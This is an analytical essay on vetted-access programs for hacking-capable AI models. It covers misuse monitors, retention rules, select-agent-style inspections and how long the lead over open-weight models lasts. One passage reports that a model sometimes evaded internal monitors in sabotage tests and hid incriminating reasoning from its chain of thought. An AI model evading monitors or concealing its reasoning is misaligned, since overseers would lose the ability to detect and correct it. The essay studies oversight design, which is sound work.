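It is less clear how well the monitoring works on those users. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had selected, and synthetic examples. It found performance "comparable" to GPT-5.5, which apparently means the monitor used with that older model. If so, the monitor had not improved much, while the model being monitored had become far better at hacking.

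The description of the test doesn't separate vetted customers from everyone else, but the monitor applies different rules to the two groups. For example, it restricts large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chaining for users outside the trusted access program. A high score for catching those activities among the public would be weak evidence that the monitor can catch a Red customer who does them for the wrong client.

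The same is true of OpenAI's tests for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Four private testing organizations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. That is good evidence about the public model's defenses, but a dishonest Red customer doesn't need to trick the model into writing an exploit.

A provider could measure whether its monitoring keeps up with use by asking a few partners to stage misuse without warning the reviewers, much as GAO sent fake applications to the licensing authorities. It could then count how many staged cases reached a person, and how quickly.

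### One million sessions a day

In an invented example, a provider handles one million sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious sessions | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 legitimate sessions | About 1,000 | About 998,990 |

When malicious use is rare, even an excellent detector can be wrong in more than 99% of its flags. Suppose it flags 1,009 sessions a day, of which 9 are malicious. Reviewers who can read 200 flags a day, picked at random, would see an average of about 1.8 malicious sessions (9 × 200 ÷ 1,009). They would leave 809 flags unread each day, so the backlog would exceed 24,000 after 30 days.

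The provider has several ways to improve on this:

| Change | Flags people read each day | Malicious sessions they see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1.8 |
| Ranking that puts six of the nine true flags in the top 200 | 200 | 6 |
| Five times as many reviewers | 1,000 | 8.9 |
| Automated review that dismisses 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones | About 108 | 8.1 |

Hiring more reviewers catches the most misuse, but people who understand exploits well enough to judge them are in demand elsewhere, and the provider would have to keep hiring as traffic grew. Automated review is nearly as good on these numbers and requires about half the original amount of human reading. But the real misuse it dismisses may be the most serious, since a careful criminal's work looks most like an honest test. Reviewers will never discover these mistakes if they read only what the automated reviewer passes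 on, so they should also read a random sample of what it dismisses.

None of these changes would catch the malicious session that the detector missed, but linking each customer's sessions might. If one customer ran all ten malicious sessions, nine flags on that account would stand out among 1,000 flags scattered over hundreds of thousands of accounts.

False flags in a partner program would also cluster, because one busy testing firm could produce hundreds of them. Suppose a program for vetted customers has 10,000 sessions a day, one of them malicious, and the detector still catches 90% of malicious sessions but now wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. The detector would produce about 3,000 false flags a day. Reviewers who read 200 flagged sessions at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing the malicious one, even though the program is a hundredth of the size. Ranking would also help less,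 because honest and malicious sessions would get similar scores.

### Agents that run for hours

In the example, a person can read a session in a few minutes. By February 2026, OpenAI was describing models that could work on their own for hours or days.

In one test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no further guidance on how. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents working in parallel. After 29 hours, it had a working chain of exploits against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

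If all 64 subagents had worked for the first 29 hours, they would have put in 1,856 agent-hours. If a detector had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each agent-hour, and its errors were independent, it would flag an honest project of that size at least once about 84% of the time. Real errors wouldn't be independent, since the same harmless habit could trigger the detector repeatedly, but long projects would still produce far more false flags than short ones. The provider could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

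Each flag also takes longer to judge. Suppose five people can read 200 short sessions in an eight-hour day, at 12 minutes each. If longer records take two hours each, the same team can read only 20. In the million-session example, the team would then see a malicious session about once every five or six days instead of almost twice a day.

In another test, Astra produced a working exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. If a reviewer doesn't open a flag on similar work until the next morning, they can close the account, but the customer may already have the exploit.

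Automated monitors can process far more text than people can, and they can use the chain of thought to see what an agent was trying to do. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. In adversarial tests where researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and found it generally less likely than Sol to break security rules. But as records get longer, reviewers will need to rely more on summaries and on the model's reasoning, which has become somewhat less informative.

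### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Finding attacks spread over many requests requires keeping those requests. Many businesses have zero data retention contracts, in which the provider promises not to keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety systems it had been using with such contracts judged each interaction separately.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models. The rule covers both the restricted Mythos models and the public Fable models, which add more safeguards to the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries a forbidden request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, looking for one that gets through. It also mentions state espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

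By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. When automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each review. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

Such attacks do happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a September report from Anthropic about an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case supports Anthropic's argument, but it doesn't show how many such attacks would get past checks on single requests.

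The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, the company acknowledged that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

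### Two systems for reading without staff

OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions without any OpenAI employee seeing the content. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

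When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Each alert arrives as a "Safety Case," which Pogorelec says contains no prompts or responses.

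| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud host | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who receives alerts | The provider | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
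| Status | In force since June | In public beta since November | Early customers were testing it in August |

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but it is unclear whether it did so.

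Anthropic's system works through the company's own platform and the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's is planned. Some services don't work with the system because they require Anthropic to store data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists batch processing and the company's hosted agents among them.

While it was building the system, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. By its own argument, this gave up some ability to detect attacks by those customers for most of the autumn. The exception was narrower than the old contracts. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies only to customers' own internal business applications, the real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw it after misuse. The exception didn't extend to the restricted Mythos models.

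The permanent system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, extends to restricted models. Anthropic's documentation in early December included Mythos 5.2 among the models that eligible organizations could use with it. A vetted partner could therefore hold the only lasting record of what it had asked a restricted model to do.

Flagged sessions may be an exception. The same documentation warns that Anthropic may keep them for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. This is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account, in which Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage, but the warning may have been written for the older contracts.

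### What the software can read

Even when a provider's employees can't see customer data, the provider's software has to decrypt it to scan it. Customers therefore need a way to confirm that the software does only what the provider promised. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before Anthropic's beta, found few technical details about either system and no independent audit.

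One possible method is confidential computing, which OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, though the abstract doesn't name Private Safety Processing. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running in that protected part. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates would matter a great deal for misuse detection, because the provider has to change its detectors as attacks change, and customers would have to check each new version.

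### What each arrangement could miss

Anthropic deletes unflagged sessions after thirty days, but exploits can surface months after someone writes them. A provider trying to trace a leaked exploit, or to find the flaws an expelled partner had collected, could search unflagged sessions only from the last month. Keeping data for a year would help investigators, but it would also greatly increase the amount that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

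Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a partner's key, or an agent acts outside its instructions, the partner's security team knows which tests it had scheduled and can recognize the problem faster than Anthropic could. But this requires the partner to have such a team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Those banks have large security departments, but a sixty-person testing firm might assign the alerts to one of its testers.

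Letting a partner monitor its own use works badly when the partner, or somebody senior there, is responsible for the misuse. Peter Williams oversaw the investigation into his own thefts, and an insider could do the same at a partner that holds the records and receives the alerts. Anthropic's enforcement systems may still act against such a partner, but Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what information those systems would receive.

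OpenAI's design is better in this respect because the company gets its own signal and can close the account without the partner's agreement. However, the signal may be too vague to use on vetted customers. An alert for severe exploit development could indicate a crime or routine work at a firm with Red access. OpenAI would need to see the content to tell them apart, and its announcement leaves that review to the customer. Paragon faced a similar problem when it needed the Italian government's cooperation to find out who had targeted a journalist. OpenAI could require vetted customers to let it see flagged work or lose their access, as Paragon did when it ended its Italian contracts. That would reduce the privacy the system was built to protect, but only for customers who had asked for unusually dangerous tools.

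## Inspection, incident reporting and removal of partners

When a provider's own records don't show a partner's failure, the provider depends on the partner to report it, an inspector to find it, or an outsider to notice it, as when Bloomberg revealed that strangers were using Mythos Preview. The US Federal Select Agent Program has relied on inspections and mandatory reports since 2003. The law gives the program powers over laboratories, but an AI company can get such powers over its customers only if they agree to them in a contract.

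### From registration to removal

A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent tells the Federal Select Agent Program which organisms it will keep, who will handle them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. If the laboratory later wants to add a room, an organism or a new line of research, it has to ask for approval again. According to its annual report, the program reviewed and approved 960 changes in 2024, and 551 of them altered the description of existing work. This review is a formal check on scope creep, but it can be slow. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) reports that one laboratory lost a grant because its approval took more than a year.

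Every laboratory keeps an inventory of what it holds and names a responsible official, who answers for its compliance. The laboratory needs permission before sending a select agent to anyone else. Inspectors return at each renewal and at least once in between. They compare the inventory with the vials in the freezers, check the locks and training records, and interview staff. One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a complicated one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

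Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release of a select agent must tell the program immediately, even if their laboratory isn't registered. A loss means the laboratory can't account for an agent, and a release means a worker may have been exposed or the agent got past the main containment barriers.

Penalties increase with the seriousness of the problem. A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a corrective action plan, under which the program monitors the repairs. If it declines, it must fix the problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration when there is a danger to health, and can revoke it for the worst or most persistent failures. As of 2017, investigators at the two departments that run the program could fine a laboratory up to $500,000 per violation. The FBI handles possible crimes. A laboratory that leaves voluntarily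 must prove that it destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. An AI company has no equivalent way to account for the exploits that a departing partner has saved.

The program rarely uses its strongest penalties. It suspended or revoked only ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, and none in 2024.

### What a rise in reports can show

At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people with clearance. It carried out 196 inspections that year and received nine reports of loss, 273 of release and none of theft. One laboratory found what it had lost, and the other eight losses were record-keeping problems. None of the releases made anyone ill.

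In 2018 there had been eight losses and 193 releases, according to an official letter quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group. Reported releases rose by 41% in six years, although the number of registered laboratories was falling for most of that time. Given who sent the reports, this increase does not necessarily mean that safety declined.

| 2024 | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
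|---|---|---|
| Reports of releases | 83 | 190 |
| People who received medical monitoring or treatment | 69 | 876 |

The unregistered laboratories include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only afterwards that it contained a select agent. The number of reports from these laboratories can rise because more patients are infected or because more staff know that they have to report. The longer trend also suggests better reporting. In a report to Congress, the health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) counted 83 thefts, losses and releases in the almost four years to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The 2024 total was 13 times that yearly average, and it's hard to believe that accidents had become 13 times as common.

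A rise in reports can be a real warning, but the total alone isn't enough to tell. It would help to know how serious each incident was, how much work the laboratories were doing, and whether the laboratory or someone else noticed the problem. A partner that reports nothing for years may be very careful, or it may not be reporting its incidents.

### The Dugway shipments

An Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed anthrax spores with gamma rays and supplied them to laboratories developing detectors and medical tests. Dead spores are useful for this because they keep their outer shell. Dugway's staff tested each batch for growth and then issued a "death certificate".

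In May 2015 a company competing to sell detectors to the government decided to test its sample before using it. Live anthrax grew from the sample, and the company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The Defense Department's four laboratories that killed anthrax then tested all 96 batches they still had, according to *Opening Statement* (Hassell, 2015), a department official's testimony to Congress. Seventeen contained live spores, and all 17 were among the 33 batches from Dugway. Dugway had produced another 53 batches that could no longer be tested. If those had failed at the same rate, about 27 of them would also have contained live spores.

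By July the department had traced live samples to 86 laboratories that Dugway had supplied directly, and the CDC had found 106 more that got theirs secondhand from those laboratories. The rules exempted dead spores from registration, so laboratories without clearance for anthrax could receive them and pass them on. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) later put the total at 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 shipments between 2004 and 2015. Thirty-one people began precautionary treatment, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the samples were liquid and contained few live spores.

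The Defense Department's first review, in July 2015, found no single root cause. According to Inside Defense, staff seemed to have followed their procedures correctly, but the procedures were deficient in the radiation dose, the testing and the prevention of contamination. Hassell testified that the main problem was a lack of specific, validated standards for killing spores and checking that they were dead. Dugway also made large batches and tested only a small part of each, very soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may not yet have recovered enough to grow.

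Suppose that ten live spores remain in a batch and the laboratory tests 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so even a test that detects every spore in its sample has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. To cut that chance to 5%, the laboratory would have to use up about a quarter of the batch. Similarly, an AI company that reads a random 5% of a partner's sessions would have about a 60% chance of missing a partner that misused ten of them.

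The Army's own investigation, finished in December, was more critical of the staff. It found a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, and it found that some people had manipulated death certificates or filled them in carelessly. It identified twelve people for the Army to consider holding accountable. But it couldn't establish that their failures had caused the shipments, since even careful staff would have been relying on poorly understood science. The December account is probably more reliable on the staff's conduct, because the investigators spent five days at Dugway and took their own samples.

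The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the record of a hearing in July 2015, describes a clear earlier warning. In 2007, Dugway sent supposedly dead anthrax to a research facility, which tested it and found live spores. Investigators from the health department's inspector general then discovered that Dugway's own test had shown live spores and that Dugway had ignored the result. They sent Dugway a letter telling it to examine its practices but didn't fine it, because a fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another.

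Dugway also kept finding growth in batches it had just irradiated, and it routinely irradiated them again. A CDC official told the committee that Dugway should have realized from this that its method left too little margin for error.

### Why inspectors missed it

The U.S. Army found that inspectors visited every two or three years, and that laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their select agent work. The inspectors therefore saw little of an ordinary working day. At Dugway, they read written procedures and looked at the condition of the building, but they didn't review how the laboratory produced dead spores or check that its method worked. The program later told GAO that laboratories were responsible for verifying their own procedures.

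The company that raised the alarm needed harmless spores, so it tested the ones it had instead of trusting the certificate. Testing them was much simpler than an inspection.

Removal was slow too. The CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on August 28, 2015, more than three months after the company's call, and suspended it for all other select agents three days later. The agency acted after Army investigators found contamination outside the main containment barriers in one of Dugway's laboratories.

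Dugway was the worst known incident in which a laboratory failed to kill pathogens completely, but GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that the total number of such incidents from 2003 through 2015 was unknown.

### GAO's criticism and the reforms

GAO's 2017 review found shortcomings in the program's independence, inspections, expertise, openness and enforcement. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program and also own laboratories that it inspects. They had agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, and a 2015 change to the agreement gave the CDC the lead at all of the department's laboratories. After that, the department's inspectors still led at least three inspections of its own laboratories. Officials said they had overlooked the change.

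Enforcement also looked uneven. Only one of the ten laboratories that had lost registration or been suspended by 2016 was federal. The program had referred some laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill pathogens completely, but it did not refer the health department's own laboratories over two such incidents in 2014.

Laboratory staff and outside experts told GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials. A thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, who had anthrax spores in his own care, an inventory would have done little to stop him. Some inspectors checked that nicknames in the records, such as "Rob", matched registered names, such as "Robert". Yet the program had received no reports of theft since 2003, and the recent failures had been accidents. Officials replied that Congress had created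 the program to prevent terrorism and that a lock is much easier to check than safe laboratory technique.

Both have a point. Inspectors can easily spend their time on what they can measure, but a lack of reported thefts doesn't prove that the security measures are unnecessary.

GAO reports that the agencies have since carried out all 11 of its recommendations. In December 2017 they adopted a joint procedure to ensure that neither leads inspections of its own laboratories. An outside review followed in 2019, and by September 2020 the program was scheduling inspections using scores for each laboratory's size, organisms and past violations. It had already decided to make visits between renewals unannounced, and new rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods of killing pathogens.

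The validation rule addresses the Dugway failure most directly. With the scores, inspectors might have gone to Dugway sooner, given its record, but this would have helped only if they had looked at production. The program still belongs to the two agencies whose laboratories it oversees, so the reforms manage the conflict of interest without removing it.

Inspection reports now go out faster. In 2016 the CDC missed its 30-day target for 27% of them, and one took 224 business days. According to a Federal Select Agent Program summary (2026), the program sent out 88% within 30 business days in 2025.

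Inventory checks also miss material that nobody knows is there. In 2014, for example, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require laboratories to report discoveries of select agents and to inspect themselves every year.

### Reporting and suspension in AI programs

OpenAI's participant terms require customers to notify the company immediately if they know of or reasonably suspect unauthorized use of their credentials, including use by their own staff for a purpose OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents and set new conditions. It can therefore act much faster than the CDC did with Dugway.

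The duty to report is weaker than it looks because a report can be expensive for the customer. The terms make most customers pay any damages that OpenAI owes to a third party because someone misused their credentials, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. A security firm that suspects an employee of attacking a hospital would have to report evidence that could end its access and leave it owing a great deal of money. OpenAI could strengthen the incentive to report by promising more lenient treatment to partners that report a problem before anyone else finds it.

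The terms don't mention inspections, though OpenAI could require them as a condition of continued access. It is unclear whether OpenAI repeats its security check for GPT-6 Cyber customers. A single check at the start would not catch security problems that develop later.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some failures in detail, but without the kind of numbers that the select agent program publishes. The omissions include how many accounts the Daybreak Blue fault affected. A useful annual report would give the number of partners, suspensions and removals, and would separate the incidents that partners reported from those the provider or an outsider found. If outsiders kept finding most of the incidents, the reporting duty would not be working.

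The first company to disclose its incidents would probably look bad, because a company that disclosed 40 would seem more dangerous than a rival that disclosed none. Companies would therefore need to agree on definitions and publish together, or a government would have to require disclosure.

### The case for an outside inspector

An outside inspector wouldn't lose revenue by recommending that a provider expel a large customer. It could also inspect a company such as Cisco once for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain already has an outside inspector for laboratories, the Health and Safety Executive, which owns none of the laboratories it oversees and had 434 high-containment laboratories on its register in 2017. But independence alone doesn't make an inspector careful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was independent when it licensed the company GAO had invented.

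An inspector would need to look at how partners use the models. It could pick several tests from a partner's records without warning and call the clients to confirm they had agreed to them. It could try to reach the internet from a practice network that the partner believed was sealed, a check that might have exposed the open connections at Irregular. When a privacy arrangement prevents the provider's staff from reading flagged sessions, the inspector could read them instead and report only whether the work was authorized.

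The select agent program gives a rough idea of the cost. The two agencies spent about $26.5 million on it in fiscal 2016, when they oversaw 276 laboratories, or about $96,000 per laboratory. At that rate, inspecting 200 AI partners would cost about $19 million a year. Inspecting the 2,000 organizations and workspaces OpenAI had approved by September would cost about $192 million a year, less than a fifth of the subsidies OpenAI has promised defenders. Finding the staff could be harder, since the program had 62 inspector positions in 2017 and 2,000 partners would need around 450 at the same ratio.

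The stronger objection to inspection is the need for secrecy. An inspector who read partners' records would learn about unfixed flaws at hospitals, banks and power companies, so the inspector's own computers would become a prime target for attackers. The inspector could reduce this danger by reading the records on the partner's premises and taking away only conclusions.

Published findings could also help attackers, so the select agent program doesn't disclose where registered laboratories are or the details of their violations. It publishes totals, and it has agreed to share common violations and their causes with laboratories so they can learn from one another. The same approach would suit AI partners, but the public couldn't tell from totals whether the inspector was lenient with the biggest companies. GAO could find uneven enforcement in the select agent program because it had access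 to officials and enforcement records. An AI inspector would need an auditor with similar access.

The case for inspection is strongest for partners with the least restricted models, such as those in Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized tiers and the customers approved for GPT-6 Cyber. Inspecting a clinic that receives only finished security reports would cost far more than the harm it could plausibly prevent.

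## What strict vetting costs and how long it stays useful

A vetting program can fail even if no partner leaks anything. It can shut out the people it was meant to help, or keep restricting a capability that attackers have already obtained elsewhere.

### Anthrax and Ebola research under the select agent laws

The United States tightened its control of select agents with the PATRIOT Act and a 2002 bioterrorism law. *Pathogen Security*, a review of how the rules affected science, cites a warning from Casadevall and Relman that such policies could hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable.

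Dias and colleagues tested that worry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 by comparing the literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They counted the papers, authors and new authors each year, and traced which organizations published together. On these measures, both fields grew after 2002, and more organizations collaborated.

However, Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that every $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterwards.

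If the number of papers rose while papers per dollar fell that far, funding must have grown more than fivefold. A field that gets money that quickly will probably spend a lot of it on secure buildings, equipment and training before it publishes anything. Vaccine development also costs more per paper than basic research, and scientists may have withheld some results for security reasons. *Pathogen Security* likewise concludes that the rules alone can't explain the higher cost.

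Author turnover is better evidence against the rules, because it rose in anthrax and Ebola research but not in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium Dias and colleagues used for comparison. The delays are even easier to blame on the rules. The Scientist reported that clearance times had risen from about a month to between six and nine months, and that one wait for a sample lasted nine months. An AI model can be out of date after nine months, though anthrax changes little in that time.

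### Defenders who are refused or dropped

Axios reported that by August 2026 many defenders were running into high refusal rates on all the leading AI models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of multi-stage hacking. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped an unapproved user at the first prompt of every task, but with Red Team approval the model completed as many tasks as it did with no safeguards. A penetration tester whom Anthropic wrongly denies approval therefore loses all of that help.

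Some users lost access they already had. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who had held Blue access for over a month reports that it disappeared without an email or warning. Support blamed a verification fault and told the user to reapply. The new check found the account ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. Two other people in the thread had also lost access, and one of them exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support system without learning why.

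Three complaints don't show how common this was, and OpenAI may have had good reason to refuse all three. But a freelance tester in that position has lost a tool in the middle of a job and doesn't know what to fix.

AI adds to open-source maintainers' work whether or not they are given the model. Research quoted in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

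OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to help open-source projects. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative pays security researchers to check reports and patches before a maintainer sees them, and gives projects credits and conditional access to its scanning tool. More than 30 projects had signed up by June. In August, Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security. These efforts are useful, but many projects need help, and Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 of them by November.

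People can also be excluded because of where they are. In the month before its June announcement, OpenAI set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. A bank in a poorer country outside these arrangements still benefits when somebody else fixes a flaw in software it uses, but it can't use the restricted models to test its own systems. It may have to wait for a similarly capable downloadable model, which criminals will get on the same day.

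### How long the lead lasts

Supporters of a closed list argue that it lets partners find and fix flaws while attackers have nothing comparable, so fewer flaws remain when similar models spread. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast people repair their software.

The lead over open-weight models matters most because anyone can download one, strip out its safeguards and keep it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

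The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap using cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model tries to break into. In July it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, when Anthropic was reserving that level of skill for vetted organizations. It became free to download about five months later, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November.

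Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended range where both models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed there every time. Each new model starts a new lead of roughly half a year as the previous model's lead runs out.

For biology, there seems to be no estimate in months of how far restricted models are ahead of open ones, and for specialized tools there may be no lead to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of one open model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained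 it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

Here, novices' lack of laboratory skill may protect people better than a head start does. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' laboratory work. In a separate study of purely digital tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

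### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By October, partners and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found more than 134,000 verified flaws, with over 33,000 rated high or critical so far. But outsiders can't see how many of these the partners have fixed. KIberblick, a German AI news site, points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's public figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that "there's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

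The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Still open | 1,499 | 4,458 |

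The share of reports patched doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. At the average pace since May, just under 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. Some of the backlog isn't real, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. The dashboard may also miss some fixes.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, is much harsher. It compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with the 217 that the public ledger marks as fixed, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those findings, and maintainers can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Anthropic's dashboard also counts patches differently from its ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle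 In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, so its count has since risen by about 208, compared with the ledger's 15. It is unclear why the two differ so much. Even by the dashboard's higher count, seven of every eight reported flaws were still open.

OpenAI's numbers look far better. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and automated checks had classified over 500,000 more as fixed. OpenAI didn't give the total found or say how serious they were, and it isn't clear how much of this depended on vetted access. Some of the difference is probably because Codex Security is used by the programmers who own the code, so they can fix a flaw themselves instead of persuading an overworked stranger to do it.

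Other people are finding the same flaws. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Wiz discovered it independently. Coordinating the response took two months. More than 1,600 entries in Anthropic's ledger are marked as duplicates. Some of those flaws would have been fixed without Anthropic, which makes the program look less valuable. But if honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, so it is dangerous to delay fixing them.

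### When the lead ends before the repairs do

In a hypothetical example, partners find 1,000 flaws a month and have a six-month lead. Checking and reporting a flaw takes one month, writing the patch takes two, and getting users to install it takes one more.

| End of month | Found | Reported | Patched | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
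| 4 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

When attackers get a similar model at the end of month six, two thirds of the known flaws are still open on users' machines, even though nobody was especially slow. The share left open is the repair time divided by the lead, or four months out of six. Doubling the lead or halving the repair time would reduce it to a third. Doubling the lead would get more fixes installed, 8,000 compared with 4,000 from halving the repair time, but a provider can't do much to slow its rivals down.

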